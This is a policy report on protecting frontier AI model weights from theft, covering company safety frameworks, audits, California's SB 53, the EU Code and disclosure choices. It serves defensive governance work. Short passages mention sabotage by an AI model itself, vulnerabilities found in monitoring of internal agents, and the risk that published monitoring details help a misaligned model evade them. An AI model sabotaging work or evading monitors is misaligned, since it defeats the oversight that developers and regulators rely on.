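xAI's sentence is the closest to one from a security strategy, because it names an attacker and describes the present. But xAI gave almost no account of the measures behind it, so a reader has to take the claim on trust. Google DeepMind's use of RAND's scale makes its targets the easiest to compare with other companies', although it promises less firmly than the numbers suggest.

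OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not identify the attackers it is meant to stop, possibly because the company uses it as the public summary of the framework it gives the EU's AI Office. The EU Code requires the full text to name the attackers, so European officials may know which thieves OpenAI expects to stop, while its customers and members of Congress do not.

### Grading the texts

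*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR had counted. The graders, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

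Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and it may be fairer to compare these low scores with what the companies have already shown to be possible. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The graders scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because the companies relied on words like "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold the companies to account.

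Readers can learn very little about security in particular from the totals. The graders divided their criteria into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The best scores in these areas were 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%. Their average is 54%, the same as the overall figure, so each area apparently counts for a quarter of the total. Measures against theft are only one of three kinds of treatment, so a company could describe its security perfectly and gain far less than 25 points for it.

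Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would lose points. The scores predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI's second framework, published in May.

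Grading companies on what they write also creates a bad incentive. A company can raise its score in an afternoon by adding a paragraph about auditors, whereas moving unprotected backups to secure storage might take months and not raise the score at all. An official who uses these grades should treat a low score as a reason to ask questions, but should not treat a high score as evidence that the company could stop a thief.

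### Whether companies plan for enough security

Critics of the frameworks argue that the promised security is too weak even if companies deliver it. The highest level in the table is SL4, which Google DeepMind recommends for AI that can fully automate AI research, but the SL5 draft is aimed mainly at developers approaching that point. If a foreign state stole such a model, the developer would lose the lead that might have allowed it to slow down and work on safety. Companies also can't wait for proof that they need SL5, because preparing takes years.

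Companies answer that a developer that adopts very strong security alone may lose to one that does not. Anthropic made this argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026, saying that if a careful developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The previous version required Anthropic to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

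The two lists differ greatly on security. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protection roughly in line with SL4. It also recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, should be unable to use the models for catastrophic harm. Its own plan for that stage includes "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats. But Anthropic does not commit in the plan to reaching SL4 by the time it has such a model.

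The argument about competition has some force because a thief needs to rob only one of several companies with similar models. It is much weaker for the leading company, because a thief can't steal an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. But a company will rarely have clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Every company could also excuse itself by pointing to the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

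Most companies publish only what they plan to do. Anthropic lists its plans beside what it thinks the industry needs, which is an improvement because readers can see where it plans to do less.

### Anthropic's change on insiders

Critics also charge that companies narrow a standard when they are about to miss it. Their main example is a change that Anthropic made on 14 May 2025. Until then, its ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The new version excluded all insiders under a state's influence and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined the latter by their access, not their skill, so the term covered anyone who could get even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, the company announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

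Anthropic explained the change in its log. The biological threat that ASL-3 was meant to address involved many people using a model without safeguards. The company thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals on almost any topic, than from theft. It thought the employees who might be able to steal the weights were too few to affect the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could automate some AI research, but for those the company worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

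A company can block a jailbreak once it finds it, but it can't recall a stolen model. The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete, because it covers how likely the two events are and not how long their effects last. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people use a jailbreak for 14 days before the company blocks it, and that 1,000 people would use a stolen model for a year. The theft gives them about 26 times as many days of unguarded use, so it would matter as much as the jailbreak even if it were 26 times less likely. Few people own the computers needed to run a frontier model, but one dishonest employee would be enough to steal one, and a thief could rent out access to the copy.

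The exclusion also affects defenses against outside attackers. A criminal who takes over an employee's account has the same access as the employee, so a control that cannot stop the employee may not stop the criminal either. If Anthropic replied that it defends against stolen logins separately, with measures such as hardware keys and unusual-activity alerts, it would need to explain which measures work against an impostor but not against the real employee.

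The timing supports the critics, since Anthropic weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. But the timing does not prove their explanation, because a company may also examine a standard's wording most closely when it is about to apply it. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating in May 2025 whether it met the old standard, which a security strategy would have required it to do.

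Anthropic had narrowed its security promises before. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect less capable models from distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers), saying that those models had not yet reached potentially harmful capabilities. Outsiders know about both changes because Anthropic records them. Stelling and colleagues found that some other commitments had weakened without clear justification. Without a log, it is hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat, and critics who count only documented changes will be hardest on the company that documents the most.

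### A delay that no rule required

Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. The best example so far is Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November 2026, to delay its next training run from November to January, partly for security. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models and onto work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

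Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training earlier in the year. Those pauses followed incidents with their agents, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted the November decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the decision came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. New shareholders might have preferred speed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei also said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

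This is good evidence that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice for security when no law requires it, but weaker evidence that frameworks bind companies. Anthropic says in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing even when the written conditions do not apply, but it keeps that decision for itself. A different chief executive, or the same one facing a close competitor, could have started training in November without breaking any promise.

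The delay may not slow AI development much, because other companies can keep training in the meantime. But it could improve security a lot if Anthropic used the time to close an important gap. To judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know which attackers could have stolen the weights in November and which still could in January.

Amodei used the announcement to call for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such laws would require companies to take steps that are now mostly left to their own judgement under their frameworks.

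### When a framework becomes a legal document

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. California's SB 53 and the EU Code both adopted ideas that companies had developed voluntarily, such as capability thresholds, and both require developers' frameworks to cover security.

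Anyone who has to write such a document can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and free for anyone to copy. The August 2025 version mainly followed the EU Code. In November METR added the requirements of California's SB 53 and marked each passage as coming from European law and the Code, from SB 53, or from neither. A lawyer can therefore see which passages a company could delete without breaking a rule. The new version also has sections on risk reports about internal use and on recording changes, which correspond to duties in SB 53.

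The example shows how a framework can include a real security target. In the August version, one threshold is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The imaginary developer must reach RAND's SL3 before it develops such a model. OpenAI's description of Astra suggests that it is well past that threshold. The draft also includes estimates of when the imaginary developer's models will reach higher thresholds, which would warn a developer like Larkfield to start building its defences.

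METR does not believe the example draft would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and says the text may not fully comply with either set of rules. A company that copied it would have the right headings but would still have to supply the facts about its own systems.

Large developers have responded to the new laws by separating their legally required commitments from their voluntary ones. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation of its approach, including where it goes beyond the law. Anthropic likewise keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

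This separation may lead developers to put their precise promises in voluntary policies, which nobody can enforce, and to keep the promises in their legally required frameworks too vague to break. Suppose Larkfield promises to reach SL3 by September 2027. If it puts the promise in its California framework and misses the date, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If it puts the promise in a voluntary policy, it mainly risks embarrassment, so its lawyers will probably recommend the voluntary policy.

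Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for the precise version in confidence, as the EU Code does. Larkfield can help by keeping its security facts together in the security strategy and drawing on them for both frameworks. For every threshold in either framework, the strategy should state the security level Larkfield has promised, the level it has reached, and the date by which it expects to close the gap. If Larkfield expects to cross the threshold before that date, it already knows it will have to delay the model or break its promise.

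## Proving the account and deciding what to publish

Larkfield writes in its strategy that two people must approve each copy of its weights, but this is not evidence that they do. The company can get such evidence from its own auditors, outside auditors, hired testers or government inspectors. Each would learn something different about the rule, and some of their findings would be unsafe to publish.

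### What each kind of check can show

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that these auditors should have unrestricted access to information, so they can investigate more deeply and more often than most outsiders. At Larkfield, they could compare a year's log of copies with the log of approvals and find every copy that only one person had approved.

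An internal auditor can examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it or the way managers make decisions. For a security strategy, the systems matter most, because passing behavioural tests doesn't make a model harder to steal. Audits of systems also stay accurate for longer, since logs and access controls change more slowly than models. But the company pays its internal auditors, so outsiders have less reason to trust them. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. The EU Code allows this, because although signatories must make someone responsible for assurance about their risk management and report the results to the board, that person can be an employee.

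Outside auditors can convince people who would never take the company's word, but their conclusions hold only for what they examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an accurate audit of one part of a company can be misleading about the whole. The auditors might approve the released model while the company runs a riskier version internally, or praise the customer login system while the model weights are on exposed research servers. Similarly, an audit of Larkfield's main servers would miss its backups.

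The company also usually chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. Many developers already hold ordinary ISO and SOC 2 security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide controls or whether firms follow their own safety frameworks.

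Hired testers try to break in as a thief would, and a single success proves there is a weakness. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

A failed attack proves much less. Suppose five teams attack Larkfield independently and all fail. If each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty, since 0.55^5 is roughly 0.05. Five failures therefore can't rule out a 45% success rate with 95% confidence. To show with that confidence that it stops at least 95% of attacks, Larkfield would need 59 failures in a row. RAND assumes a leading state hacking group can spend up to $10 million on one operation, so 59 realistic tests could cost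 $590 million, almost all of Larkfield's yearly revenue. A company that claims to be at SL4 therefore has to argue why such attackers would fail and test the parts of that argument separately.

Government inspectors can arrive unannounced and demand documents if the law allows it. They may also know from intelligence reports which attackers have targeted the industry. However, inspection agencies need enough skilled staff to use what they find, and those in other industries have often had too few.

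### What written plans have achieved in other industries

For the 2025 RAND study of American security rules, Mitch and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and compared seven compliance regimes. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and the researchers had too little public data to say which regime produced the best security. The study is therefore better evidence of how such schemes fail than of how well they work.

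Each regime had four elements: a body with the authority and staff to run it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one element was weak, companies tended to leave more gaps in their security.

System security plans are most useful where the rules set goals and let each organisation choose its methods. Under the programme for high-risk chemical sites, each site had to meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. It assessed its own weaknesses and submitted a plan for meeting the standards. The Department of Homeland Security then reviewed the plan and worked with the site to improve it. This allowed for local differences. For example, a university with dangerous chemicals in one building would do better to control who enters that building than to fence the campus.

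An official who reviews a plan for approval can spot measures that would not work even if the site carried them out, while an inspector can find good measures that the site has not carried out. Under California's SB 53, developers publish their frameworks without needing approval or an inspection. The EU's AI Office receives the full text and can ask for more, but the Code does not require developers to wait for the Office's approval.

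The RAND study shows why a plan without inspection is weak evidence. American health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. Audits of a sample later found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. The Defense Department let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

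Outside checks can fail too. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health regulator's rules cover more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people. The chemical programme went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and its legal authority expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce it.

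Nuclear regulators use their inspectors more selectively. Plant operators must report performance figures and any event that could compromise security, and inspectors concentrate on operators with repeated or serious problems. An operator that falls short can lose its licence. AI regulators could inspect more thoroughly because they would oversee only a handful of frontier developers, but they would lack the agreed technical standards that nuclear inspectors can rely on.

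### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to strengthen security at AI developers:

- Congress could make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. A regulator would approve each developer's security plan, inspect its sites and send government testers to attack its systems. RAND expects this option to produce the strongest security and the highest costs.
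- The federal government could restrict its own use of AI to developers that submit a plan and pass an outside assessment. Developers that don't want federal business could ignore the scheme.
- Developers could form a consortium that certifies its members after an outside audit. It would have to publicise members' failures to have much effect, which might discourage companies from joining.
- Companies could continue to regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks. This costs them the least, but RAND expects it to improve security only in places.

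RAND does not recommend one option for every case, because the right choice depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. If that harm could be catastrophic, the case for compulsory standards is strong, because the other three options let the least careful developer opt out.

Under RAND's illustrative version of the first option, Larkfield's strongest model would fall into the highest tier, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Larkfield's plan would have to cover attacks by foreign states. If an inspector found a failure, Larkfield would get a deadline to correct it, such as 30 days for a critical one. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million a day.

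RAND also suggests capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. For Larkfield, the cap would be $12 million, which its fines would reach on the first extra day. SL4 would cost the company $120 million a year, so avoiding the fine would not by itself justify the expense. The regulator's power to halt training would be a much stronger incentive.

### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Readers also need to know how closely an auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit deserves. These are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which measure the strength of a company's protections, but a thorough audit might show with great confidence that a company was only at SL1.

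| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Earliest feasible date, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, through its ordinary interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Several systems, decision records, past incidents and staff from different teams | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
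| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors would probably read Larkfield's approval rule and accept the company's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, they could check a sample of approvals and ask engineers what happens when a colleague is away. At AAL-3, they could watch copying as it happened, and at AAL-4 they would also consider whether Larkfield had faked the log.

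Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 is too low for a security strategy, because auditors who examine one system and trust most of what the company tells them are unlikely to find a forgotten backup. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost Larkfield about 0.17% of its revenue. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the paper also proposes limits on auditors' conflicts of interest and a body to oversee auditors.

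### Which audits have taken place

Few audits had reached even AAL-1 by the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, METR published the first assessment of the risks from internal models at several companies. For that assessment, METR had access to the strongest internal models of four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These reviews mainly concern what models might do, so they are weak evidence about whether the models could be stolen.

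The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but finds that companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent ones. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract for a narrow audit that doesn't cover its model weights.

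American state law does not yet fill this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it does not require them to commission an audit. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), without a strong requirement for outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely for security, because the attorney general has no easy way to learn that a company is not following its written approval rule.

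Defenders of California's frontier AI law see it as a first step. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They concede that the state needs stronger ways to assess those claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois and New York have also enacted frontier AI laws.

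Legislators are now considering compulsory audits. A California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). At least one large developer, OpenAI, supports the general idea (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is useful but overstates how established AI auditing is. AI auditors do not yet have detailed standards like those accountants work to, or a public oversight board like the one for auditors of listed American companies. Until they do, a developer that announces an audit should state which systems the audit covered, when it took place, who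 paid for it and whether the developer refused any of the auditors' requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds something without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do.

### Sorting what to publish

Readers need detail to check a security strategy, but some details would help attackers. To decide which details are safe to publish, a developer can adapt a principle of the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. If a safeguard would still work against a thief who had read about it, the developer can usually describe it in public. For example, a developer could disclose that it has a two-person approval rule, but not the size of transfer that sets off an alarm, because a thief could stay just below it.

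| Item | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company aims to stop, and by when | The public | Readers cannot judge the safeguards without it |
| Rules for approving copies, and the job title responsible | The public | The rules still work if a thief knows them |
| Scope, date and assurance level of each audit | The public | Readers can see what nobody has checked |
| Help for staff who face threats | The public | Staff and their families need to know about it |
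| Copies with weaker protection, until the company fixes them | Regulators only | A thief would go there first |
| Exact number of people who can copy the weights, if it is small | Regulators only | It helps a spy work out whom to approach |
| Alert thresholds and limits on outgoing data | Regulators only | A thief could plan around them |
| Full audit and test reports | The board and regulators only | They show which attacks nearly worked |
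| Locations of all copies, with the names of people who can approve copying | Nobody in a single document | Whoever stole it would know where to go and whom to threaten |
| Unrepaired flaws, with working methods of attack and the systems affected | Nobody in a single document | Together they amount to instructions for a break-in |

The last two rows still allow the company to keep records. Larkfield's inventory can list locations and numbers of people, while the names stay in the system that controls access. An inspector could read each part on site without taking away a combined copy. The strategy should not contain passwords or encryption keys.

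Some items will move between rows of the table. For example, Larkfield can publish the weakness in its backups once it has moved them, and doing so would then show that the company finds and fixes its own mistakes. The table also depends on regulators keeping secrets, so a developer should send them the sensitive version through a secure channel and include only the technical detail they need to check its claims.

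### Redaction in California and summaries in Europe

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law does not require the developer to send it to the state, so officials may never read the removed passages unless the attorney general investigates.

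Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full text and the public gets at most a summary. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but signatories do not have to mark what they left out.

Officials therefore learn more in Europe, but the public in California can see where something is missing. If Larkfield removed its admission about the backups from its Californian framework, it would have to note that it had withheld something for security reasons. In a European summary, it could leave out the backups without saying so. Larkfield should mark its omissions in both places, because readers who later find an unmarked one will wonder what else is missing.

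Audit reports raise the same problem. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to everyone else. They want each report to state what the auditors left out and why, including any access the company refused. The public version should include that list, since a favourable conclusion means little if the auditors never saw the servers that hold the weights.

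### What to disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions that developers should answer about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research. The questions cover the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards on them and the rules for staff. They ask, for example, what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones, how long these models work without human direction, and roughly how many employees have access. Recognising that companies will not want to answer everything, the researchers give priority to four questions:

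- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The researchers also describe the risks of disclosure. Details of computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors and encourage them to speed up. A description of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. If companies had to publish what they found, they might avoid examining their own practices too closely. They might also use a rival's weaker safeguards to excuse their own.

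To address most of these risks, the researchers propose that companies publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Companies would update the account whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Keeping the sensitive details out of the public account would protect secrets, but it would do less about companies that prefer not to look for problems, because a regulator may also punish them for what it learns. The researchers admit that outsiders will struggle to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

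Answers to the four priority questions alone would leave out much of what a security strategy needs. None of the questions covers who could steal the models or how many people can copy the weights. The longer list covers staff access, but not copying specifically. Larkfield's strategy should therefore include its inventory and security targets as well as its answers to the questions.

### Scoring two versions of a strategy

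Suppose Larkfield's staff write two versions of a paragraph about its weights in December 2026. Version A reads:

"At Larkfield, we protect our deployed models from external threats with several layers of security. We encrypt model weights, restrict access to authorised people and monitor our systems at all times. Our security team tests these measures with independent experts and continually improves them."

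Version B reads:

"By September 2027 we aim to stop professional criminals and our own disgruntled staff from copying the weights of any model we hold, released or internal. Today our main servers would stop most lone hackers, but our backups at a second cloud provider would not. Since 1 December 2026, copying weights from the main servers has required approval from two people in different teams. The rule does not cover the backups, which we will move to the main servers by 31 January 2027. The head of infrastructure is responsible for the rule and the move. In November 2026, outside testers attacked the main servers for three weeks and did not reach the weights."

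A reader can score each version from 0 to 2 on six points. A score of 0 means the information is missing, 1 means it is too vague or incomplete to check, and 2 means it is specific enough to check.

| Criterion | Version A | Version B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 | 2 | A covers only "deployed" models; B covers every model |
| Named attacker | 0 | 2 | "External threats" could mean a teenager or an army |
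| Present state | 1 | 2 | A lists measures without saying how far they reach |
| Exceptions | 0 | 2 | Only B mentions the backups |
| Owner | 1 | 2 | A names a whole team; B names one job |
| Evidence | 1 | 1 | A gives no date or result; B does not name the testers |
| Total out of 12 | 4 | 11 | |

Version B is much more useful, but the score does not show whether any of it is true. Larkfield could invent the testers' names and score 12. The score also does not measure how good the security is. A company could earn full marks by explaining precisely, with evidence, that it can stop only amateurs. Another with excellent security might publish version A because its lawyers insisted. The grades for safety frameworks have the same weakness.

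The score also ignores how serious each exception is. Version B gets two points for stating that the approval rule does not cover the backups, even though those backups hold an almost complete copy of Larkfield's best model. Another problem is that the testers finished in November, before the approval rule began in December, so their failure to reach the weights is not evidence that the rule works.

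Until Larkfield has moved the backups, it should give version B to regulators and publish a shorter text. If Larkfield removes the admissions about the backups and notes that it has withheld an exception for security reasons, the shorter text loses one point for present state and one for exceptions, and its total falls to 9. It loses these points even though publishing the full version would have told thieves where to look.
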